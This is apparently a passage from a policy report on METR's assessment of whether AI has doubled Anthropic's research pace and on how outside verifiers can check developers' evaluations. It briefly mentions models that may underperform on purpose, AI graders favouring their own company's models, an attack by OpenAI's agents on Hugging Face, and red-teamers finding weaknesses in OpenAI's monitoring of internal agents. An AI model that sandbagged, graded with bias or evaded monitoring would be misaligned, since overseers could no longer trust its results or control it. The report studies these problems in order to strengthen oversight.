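It is also odd that Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview. Anthropic had removed the tasks that Mythos Preview could do reliably, which should have lowered Mythos Preview's score at least as much as Mythos 5's. The gap could be due to chance, since on a test of 100 problems the difference between two models' scores would have a standard error of about 7 points, and these two were only 4.5 points apart. Mythos 5 may also be worse at diagnosis.

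Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on CoBench but only 1.5 points higher on AECI. Thezvi equates the 1.5-point gap with about a month of progress, and guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't give it the general skills that AECI measures. If so, a specialised research model could bring Anthropic closer to full substitution without scoring much higher on AECI.

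On the acceleration condition, the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information* reports that Anthropic found its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly but short of "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) instead describes the baseline as how fast the research would go today without AI.

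According to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*, Anthropic also consulted 31 specialists for an assessment that covered fields beyond AI research, such as chips, robotics, biotechnology and energy.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its findings on 5 November, with many details redacted. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusion that in October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

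That estimate is METR's overall judgment. In a narrower calculation, AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR described this as Anthropic making roughly two years of historical progress in one.

METR converts scores to years by comparing the slope of the index before and after October 2025. In *Claude aide Anthropic à développer ses prochains modèles*, Thomas illustrates a doubled pace with an index that used to rise by 15 points a year and now rises by 30. With METR's ratio, this index would now rise by 28.5 points a year, which used to take 1.9 years. METR's interval corresponds to 22.5 to 42 points a year. Thomas adds that the estimate varies even more across the methods METR tried.

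This conversion assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. At the top, a few hard benchmarks determine how far apart the newest models score, so an unusual choice of benchmarks could make the last year's progress look larger or smaller than it was.

The example also suggests why Anthropic hadn't seen the change in February. Four months after the bend, a model on the faster path would be only 4.5 points ahead of one on the slower path. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154 on its own index, with an uncertainty range of 151.5 to 158.4. With that much uncertainty, a 4.5-point gap could easily go undetected.

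METR's figure was also higher than those Anthropic had published in the preceding weeks. According to thezvi, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, and the one for Haiku 5.5 about 1.7 times. Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher than the Haiku card's because METR included new models Anthropic hadn't released.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

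METR estimated that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October, but stressed that this was very uncertain. It was confident that the cause was not a faster increase in training compute, which was Todd's main alternative explanation. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

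Ruling out other causes doesn't by itself show how much AI contributed. Several small improvements could together explain more than any one of them, and outsiders can't check the full argument because Anthropic redacted most of it. METR found that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR thought AI's contribution had grown since then. That would fit Anthropic's earlier claim that human research explained the bend at Mythos Preview.

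Staff gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. This was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered them with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

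A twelvefold gain for individuals is compatible with a doubling for the company. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55 / 12, or about half. But the polls don't show what share of the work AI sped up, so they can't confirm the doubling either.

METR's findings support its objection from May. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting researchers and made few contributions fully autonomously, though there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more. A test of whether a model could replace a researcher would have missed most of that speedup.

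### Cotra, Anthropic and the sceptics

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that, from her reading of her colleagues' report and Anthropic's policy, "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed."

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In his statement, included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to know exactly how much. He emphasised METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. He neither accepted nor rejected the claim that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, and promised a report in the coming weeks that would cover where the company stood.

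McCandlish's point about autonomy weighs against full substitution but not against a doubling of progress. His point about uncertainty applies to both.

METR itself pointed out several weaknesses. The index covers easily verified tasks, and the baseline years may have been unusually slow. Automation could also speed up progress further, which would make METR's figure too low.

thezvi writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This makes it less likely that METR chose its methods to get a doubling, though flaws in the index could still make the result wrong.

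### The July models and the October models

Anthropic's August verdict covers its models as of 15 July, while METR's estimate describes the company in October. Models 3 and 4 finished training between August and October, so Anthropic could have been right in August even if it had crossed the threshold by November.

Whether it was right depends partly on the shape of the curve. If progress sped up once, in October 2025, and has run at 1.9 times the old pace ever since, then the pace was the same in July as in October and, by the index alone, slightly less than double the old one. In that case, the later models made the estimate more precise but didn't change the pace.

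Suppose instead that the pace rose steadily from 1.0 in October 2025 to 2.8 in October 2026. Its average over the year is again 1.9. By mid-July the pace would have reached about 2.4, but the average since October would have been only about 1.7. The pace could then have doubled in the spring, months before the average did. Anthropic needed to estimate the current pace in its August report, and an average over many months is too low whenever the pace is rising.

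A model's help also takes time to affect the index. Model 4's score partly reflects the help that earlier models gave to the people who built it. If progress had doubled by October, models available in the summer must have contributed. The October models' scores are therefore evidence about what the July models could do, but Anthropic didn't have those scores in August.

### Baselines

Whether progress is "twice as fast" also depends on the baseline. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic's policy requires the pace to be double both what the company would expect without significant AI help and the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help.

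These comparisons give different results even if everyone accepts METR's estimates. At twice the baseline pace, Anthropic makes two years of baseline progress in one year. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still have been 1.2 times as fast as in the baseline period. Doubling that would require 2.4 times the baseline pace, so METR's central estimates fall short. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the actual pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the baseline to be double the pace without AI.

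But AI also helped during the baseline years. If it had already made progress 10% faster then, the pace without AI would have been lower than METR's baseline, so twice that pace would be less than twice the baseline.

The February version of Anthropic's policy used an earlier baseline, 2018 to 2024. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models. In the table, METR's baseline pace is 1 and the current pace is 2.

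| Anthropic's current pace compared with | Pace needed for a doubling | Result at a pace of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The pace from March 2024 to October 2025 | 2.0 | Just reached |
| The same, if AI had already added 10% in those years | 1.8 | Reached |
| Today's expected pace without AI, if AI caused 80% of the increase | 2.4 | Not reached |
| The pace before April 2024, from Epoch's estimate | 1.05 | Reached |

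The last row is only a rough guide, because Epoch measures the best models from any company and Anthropic's own history may differ. The row also includes the acceleration of 2024, which may have had little to do with AI-assisted research. Even so, Anthropic would find it much harder to claim to be below the threshold with its February baseline than with its current one.

Epoch's finding also makes it less likely that METR's baseline years were unusually slow, at least for the industry as a whole. If they were slow for Anthropic, using them as the baseline could greatly overstate its acceleration. For example, if the normal pace is 1.3 times METR's baseline, a current pace of twice the baseline is only about 1.5 times normal.

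Cotra's conclusion follows easily if current progress is compared with past progress. The policy instead compares it with what progress would be today without AI. Under that comparison, the conclusion holds only if the acceleration, or AI's share of it, is larger than METR's central estimates. That part of the disagreement is about wording, and more benchmark data would not settle it.

### Public and internal models

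thezvi concedes that, with only public models, one could argue that Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year and Mythos added 8 points once, the index would rise by 23 points in the first year, about 1.5 times the normal pace. Over two years it would rise by 38 points instead of 30, and the apparent speedup would shrink to about 1.3 times.

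Adding the later internal models instead raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. This is good evidence against a one-time jump, and better evidence than staff surveys because it comes from scores on actual tasks. But outsiders can't test these models, so they depend on METR's analysis of the data Anthropic supplied.

Inconsistent dating can also inflate the measured speedup. An analyst might date older models by their public release but the newest internal ones by the end of training, two months before they would normally have come out. Fourteen months of progress would then appear to take twelve, and a true speedup of 1.6 would look like 1.9. METR can rule out this source of measurement drift by dating every model by the same event.

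Measuring Anthropic's next few models should help show whether there was a single jump. If they also fall on the steeper line, that explanation will become very hard to defend. But these measurements won't show whether the index exaggerates progress in research as a whole. That would require tests of work that is hard to verify, such as choosing which experiments to run.

### Whether a doubling is proven

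If we read METR's interval for the index as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the pace has at least doubled compared with the earlier years, and about a 5% chance that it has reached the factor of 2.7 needed in the comparison with a present without AI. These figures probably understate the uncertainty, because METR's overall range is wider than the interval.

If a developer must rule out a doubling, a 40% chance of one is far too high to treat the threshold as uncrossed, and even a 5% chance would be borderline at the usual 95% confidence. Anthropic's policy, however, reads as if the threshold is crossed only when a doubling is established, and neither a 40% nor a 5% chance would establish one.

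Besides a doubling, the policy has required since July that even greater acceleration seem likely, not just possible. METR found no significant bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. It concluded there was "a significant risk" of even faster acceleration. That finding would satisfy the April wording, but it doesn't clearly satisfy the July wording, because a significant risk can be less likely than not.

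## What independent verification would require

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace relied mainly on data that Anthropic had already produced. A verifier (an outside person or body that checks a developer's threshold verdict) can also repeat the grading, the tests or the elicitation. It has to trust the developer for whatever it doesn't repeat, so its approval is worth more when it repeats more of the work.

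### What a verifier can repeat

| What the verifier does | Errors it can catch | Errors it will miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the developer's argument | Conclusions that don't follow from the evidence, changed definitions, a weak standard of proof | Figures that are simply wrong | The unredacted report and answers to questions |
| Recomputes the statistics | Arithmetic mistakes, dropped attempts, a convenient baseline | Wrong grades | The grade of every attempt, including crashed and excluded ones |
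| Regrades stored attempts | A grader that is too harsh or too lenient | Weak elicitation, attempts the developer never stored | Full attempts with code and logs, the rubric, the grader's version and training history, any human grades |
| Reruns the test | A lucky or selected run, the wrong model version, undisclosed settings | Weak elicitation, leaked tasks | The model (which may be unreleased), the harness, the tasks and a computing budget |
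| Elicits the model afresh | A poor harness, a low token cap, refusals counted as failures, some sandbagging | Tasks that measure the wrong thing | A version that rarely refuses, the model's reasoning, permission to fine-tune, a large computing budget and several weeks |
| Measures with new tasks | Leaked tasks, a test too narrow for the threshold | Flaws in the new tasks, unclear wording in the threshold | The same access to the model, and a way to keep the tasks secret from the developer |

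None of these checks replaces the others. A verifier that builds a good new test still doesn't know whether the developer added up its own scores correctly.

Reading documents requires the least access, and it can be enough to reject a verdict. METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report using the report itself, some additional non-public material, and information Anthropic had shared for an earlier review. METR could see from these that a survey about replacing junior researchers was poor evidence about acceleration. But nobody can tell from reading alone whether the model's score of 0.613 on an internal test suite was correct.

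Recomputing can reveal how close a result was. In August, Anthropic reported that its progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Rodriguez writes that METR got 1.97 when it redid the calculation with the company's private numbers. That makes Anthropic's statement true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. Any realistic margin of error would include 2, so the result can't rule out a doubling.

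### Why running the same grader again proves so little

Suppose the invented developer reports a score of 86.4%. A verifier obtains the 1,000 stored attempts and the developer's grader, runs the grader again and also gets 86.4%. Two quite different models could have produced this score:

- The model succeeds at 80% of the tasks, and the grader passes 98% of successes and 40% of failures.
- The model succeeds at 87.5% of the tasks, and the grader passes 98% of successes and 5% of failures.

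Only the stronger model is above the 85% cut-off, but the verifier would get 86.4% in both cases, so repeating the grading gives it no reason to believe one over the other. The score is *p*·*s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*, and running the same grader again gives the same total without revealing *p*, *s* or *f*. Repeating the grading confirms only that the developer used the grader it named on the attempts it stored and counted the passes correctly.

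To estimate *s* and *f*, the verifier needs grades from people or tools that don't share the grader's mistakes. It can save time by first reading the attempts where the suspected error would show up. A developer that wants to stay below a threshold benefits from a harsh grader, so the verifier should start with the attempts graded as fails. The harsh grader in the earlier example failed 90 of 900 successful attempts and 95 of 100 unsuccessful ones. Almost half of its 185 fails were wrong, so a verifier that read 20 of them at random would expect to find about ten successful attempts.

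A lenient grader's mistakes take longer to find. With 784 correct passes and 80 false ones, only 9% of its passes are wrong, so the verifier would have to read about 100 passes to find nine mistakes. If each attempt takes 20 hours to grade, the 20 fails and 100 passes would take 2,400 hours, which is most of the 2,640 hours that six people working full time have in eleven weeks.

### Running the tests again

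A rerun on the same tasks should give nearly the same score. In the earlier example of repeated attempts, the model solves each of 100 tasks half of the time, and its results on the other 900 never change. The number of passes therefore has a standard deviation of 5, and the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 7. If the developer reported 830 passes and the verifier gets 855, chance is unlikely to explain the 25-pass difference. It is more likely that the two used different settings or different versions of the model.

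*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that companies hand their internal tests to outside organisations, which would run them, keep the tasks private and publish the results. It cites Euro NCAP, a voluntary programme that has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Outside testing would make it much harder for a developer to pick its best or worst run, but any weaknesses in the developer's tests would still affect the results.

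Fresh elicitation takes more time than developers usually give. KNKX's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before its release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, says that evaluators often need at least 20. A low score after four days may mean only that SecureBio ran out of time, though a high score would still have been informative.

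Access to a model's reasoning also helps. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) adds that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. A verifier can at least use such a checklist to make the developer state facts that the verifier can't establish itself.

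For a threshold verdict, the checklist could include questions about which model version graded the test, whether that grader or a close copy had ever supplied training rewards, and whether the company's researchers use better settings in their daily work than the testers did. A developer could answer falsely, but that would be riskier than saying nothing.

New tasks are the best protection against testing a model on material it has already seen. METR (2026) used its own time-horizon measurement and preliminary results from several unreleased evaluations, alongside Anthropic's evidence, in its March 2026 review of the sabotage risks of Claude Opus 4.6. But if the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer could record the tasks and train on them. The verifier needs an enforceable promise that the developer won't, or has to use each set of tasks only once.

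No test of a single model can show that a company's progress has doubled, so METR needed other data. According to thezvi, it saw scores for internal models, sample tasks with rubric answers, measures of training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also held about 15 interviews. The public summary of this access doesn't mention systematic regrading, so errors in the benchmark grades would probably have carried over into METR's estimate.

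### The verifier's own AI tools

A verifier with thousands of attempts to read will want help from AI, and the developer's model is often the easiest one to get. If the verifier uses Claude to check Claude's grading of Claude's work, all three steps can have the same blind spot.

Anthropic warned in a paper published on 13 November 2026 that AI judges may overlook harmful information, favour longer answers or prefer models from their own company, according to Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. On an Anthropic benchmark for judging AI safety research proposals, the tested model agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

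A verifier can estimate how many faults a tool misses by planting known ones. Suppose the verifier mixes 20 attempts with known faults into the real attempts. The developer's model finds 5 of the 20 (25%), and another company's model finds 12 (60%). Among the real attempts, the developer's model finds 15 faults and the other model finds 36. Dividing by each model's detection rate gives 15 / 0.25 = 60 and 36 / 0.6 = 60, so there are probably about 60 real faults. Without planted faults, a verifier using only the developer's model would have reported 15.

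Twenty planted faults give only a rough detection rate. The planted faults also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure when nobody knows what the tools overlook. This uncertainty is a good reason to use at least one tool from another source.

A developer is unlikely to let a verifier send confidential logs to a competitor's product. It might let the verifier run an open-weight model on a computer in the developer's offices, but the verifier should get this permission written into the access agreement before starting work.

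### Money, selection and expertise

METR takes donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. It therefore doesn't need fees from any one company, but it needs AI companies' permission to study their unreleased models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that AI companies give METR access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

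METR has acknowledged that these benefits encourage it to stay on good terms with the companies, as KNKX reports. It also disclosed that it works in a research centre that hosts some AI company staff, and that some people who worked on the evaluation had close personal relationships with such staff.

Accenture, a consulting firm, has a more ordinary conflict of interest. Its AI business, Faculty, evaluates Anthropic's models, and Accenture also helps Anthropic promote its AI tools to businesses. The two companies' press releases about the evaluation work didn't address the conflict.

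Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, says evaluators have told her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* also quotes Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, who compares AI audits to bond ratings before 2008, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She proposes that companies and governments pay evaluators from a common pool, an idea Anthropic has endorsed.

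A common pool doesn't solve the problem if the developer still chooses the verifier. Suppose five equally competent verifiers would estimate a developer's speedup at 2.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the developer can guess which will give the lowest figure, it can expect an estimate of about 1.65, even though all five are honest. Choosing the verifier by lot or having a public body assign one would prevent this.

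Over 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several outside evaluation groups the same access as the companies' own safety staff. The groups would have full editorial control and would disclose their conflicts of interest.

There may not be enough qualified people to do independent verification. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that promotes it, told NPR that the field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who specialises in assuring the safety of complex systems, says people with the right expertise will probably have had contact with the AI companies during their careers. Excluding everyone with a connection would leave verifiers who might not notice when an AI grader is wrong. It seems better to accept some connections, disclose them and keep people from reviewing their friends' work.

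### Anthropic's three tiers

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had roughly the same access to its systems as its own risk assessment teams. They have company computers and office space. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk.

The METR team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears architecture details could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share these details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Withholding them probably matters little for checking graders, because a verifier mainly needs to know what data and rewards the grader and the tested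 model have in common. Anthropic says evaluators' access should include how its models were trained.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, an evaluator investigates a narrow question and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio has this status and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights as well as employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with Faculty and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models.

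Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. In return, the six METR researchers work under enforceable agreements and apart from the rest of METR, including colleagues on other Anthropic projects. This reduces the risk of leaks, but it also prevents other METR researchers from checking the team's reasoning.

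These terms followed hard bargaining. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to sources in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators, while those it had worked with before controlled their methods and conclusions.

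Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where examiners work inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objects that large banks have whole teams of examiners and decades of established procedure. He says six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents. A regulator also sends bank examiners whether or not the bank invites them, while Anthropic chose METR and set the terms.

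### What METR could publish in November

METR's eleven-week study of acceleration ran under different terms. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the study is separate from the embedded-evaluator arrangement and began well before it. METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

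METR kept the right to publish its broad conclusions and to say whether its findings depended on redacted material. Its redaction statement, which appears in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, refers readers to a table of the key evidence METR could and couldn't discuss. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for such important questions. Much of the hidden evidence was also open to several interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

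The philosopher Toby Ord suggested another reading of the public evidence. If Mythos's much larger training run produced a one-off jump, the benchmark scores otherwise show progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left unredacted. According to Rodriguez, METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously.

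Both points may be right, but an outsider can't take the argument any further. Outsiders can use public data to partly check whether benchmark scores have accelerated. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried this, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, and ended up convinced by it. But outsiders have hardly anything to recompute if they doubt that AI caused 80% of the acceleration.

Earlier METR reports had much less redacted than the November report. In May 2026, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on four companies, stated that it noted every redaction important to its conclusions. For the GPT-5 evaluation, METR staff member Sato listed what was missing, including details of the assurance checklist and some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and said that none of it affected the conclusions or tone. Because METR publishes these statements, readers can tell that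 they have to take much more of the November report on trust.

The newer terms for embedded evaluators might not have helped much. The terms are supposed to allow only narrow categories of redaction, but Anthropic regards information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and anyone judging how much AI contributed to the acceleration would need that kind of information.

After METR's report, Anthropic changed its own verdict. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic says in its latest filing for a stock market listing that it has crossed its two-years-in-one threshold, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. It has said only that it is evaluating the implications. Normally a developer's admission that it has crossed a threshold is fairly strong evidence, because the admission goes against the developer's interests. But investors may like a company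 whose models speed up its own research, so Anthropic may also have had an incentive to say it crossed the threshold. The filing also doesn't let anyone check how Anthropic measured the pace.

### OpenAI's reviewers and public institutes

OpenAI also promised evaluators editorial independence in September. It told Reuters that it doesn't seek approval rights over the full text of their reports. Its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR has a broader right at Anthropic, where it can criticise individual redactions.

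An outside report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face shows how far a company can influence a text without changing its findings. According to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, while the researchers said their main conclusions stayed the same. Emphasis can matter a lot in a threshold verdict, because "we found no evidence of a crossing" and "we could not rule out a crossing" can describe the same results.

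Some of OpenAI's reviewers had more time than SecureBio did with Astra. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and had found several new ones. They were testing safeguards, though, and someone verifying a capability verdict would need comparable access to the graders and the attempts.

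Competitors can also check each other. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. A rival has the expertise and its own graders, but also a commercial interest in the result. The exercise also didn't cover OpenAI's GPT-5, which wasn't available, though threshold verdicts usually concern the newest model.

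Government institutes don't depend on developers for money. The UK's AI Security Institute has shown how much a low token budget can understate a model's ability, and NIST runs tests on data that models haven't seen. Both could help by repeating the elicitation and writing new tasks, which are hard to do in a review that lasts a few days. They may also be better able than a nonprofit to protect secret evidence. But they need developers to give them unreleased models, and their governments may want domestic AI companies to succeed.

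### Secrecy

McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR.

The roadmap argument is serious. If rapid self-improvement is dangerous, publishing a recipe for it would be reckless. Leaks are also possible. METR disclosed that earlier in 2026 attackers stole a key for accessing public models and later probed its public infrastructure, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

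But the argument covers what made Anthropic faster, which most facts about a grader don't reveal. A rival couldn't train a better model by learning that a grader passes 12% of failed attempts, that experts marked 200 attempts, or that the grader never supplied training rewards. The tasks and rubrics are more sensitive, especially in a test like CoBench, which uses problems the company has solved. A developer could therefore keep its tasks secret and still publish its graders' error rates.

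Critics also worry that developers decide what counts as a secret. A person familiar with past reviews told Reuters that information companies consider crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The companies have discussed having their employees observe embedded evaluators at work, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer could make staff less willing to talk, and METR has asked for private interviews. The bar on working at two companies would leave fewer of the already scarce experts available and make it harder to compare developers.

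A second verifier could see the redacted evidence and publish only its opinion on whether that evidence supports the first verifier's conclusion. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) is a partial precedent, because Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted versions of its risk report with METR, so METR could see what the public was missing. Another verifier could now do the same with METR's 100 pages. The first verifier could publish a cryptographic hash of the full report so that the second could confirm it had received the same document.

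The value of a second verifier depends on their background. Two verifiers from the same small community may misread the evidence in the same way, much as two copies of a grader share blind spots. An accountant or a nuclear safety specialist might need more help with the technical details but would be less likely to make the same mistake.

Redactions could also expire. A training method that gives Anthropic an advantage today may be common knowledge in a year, and the company could then release the evidence. The release would come too late to affect the original verdict, but a verifier has good reason to be careful if it expects readers to see its evidence eventually. thezvi wants faster action and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic. Legislators could then read the full report without it becoming public.

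### What the law asks for

California passed two laws on evaluators in 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations", and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's report on the laws mentions neither graders nor elicitation. Governor Gavin Newsom has asked a group of experts to recommend whether to set standards for an adequate audit and whether to require embedded evaluators at the companies with the most powerful models. Rules on graders would belong in the audit standards.

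The European Commission has powers that invited evaluators lack. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the developer's information is insufficient or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks. It can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. Under Article 91, it can also demand documentation, which for models with systemic risk must include a detailed description of the evaluation strategy, criteria and metrics.

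The Commission could use these powers to check elicitation, because experts with access to a model can test it with their own methods. It could also use them to check graders, since a proper description of the evaluation strategy should include the fact that an AI model did the grading. But the Act doesn't specifically require developers to keep the records needed for regrading, such as stored attempts, grader versions and human grades. If a developer has deleted them, the Commission can't regrade the tests. According to KNKX, the Act recommends that large developers use outside evaluators but doesn't require it.

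In the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceXAI pledged to monitor their models' capabilities and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. As РБК-Україна notes, the accord doesn't specify how the reviews should work. A company could apparently satisfy the pledge by hiring an auditor to read its policies, without letting the auditor regrade any test attempts.

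The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress, would write testing requirements into federal law. Bauer-Kahan argues that strong legal requirements can prevent tests that companies run only to reassure the public. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they run assessments only to comply with a law.

If a law only required a developer to say whether it had validated its AI grader, the developer could truthfully say yes after checking the grader on an older model's work. The developer would find it harder to do the minimum if the law required people to grade a random sample of the tested model's own attempts and let the auditor draw the sample.
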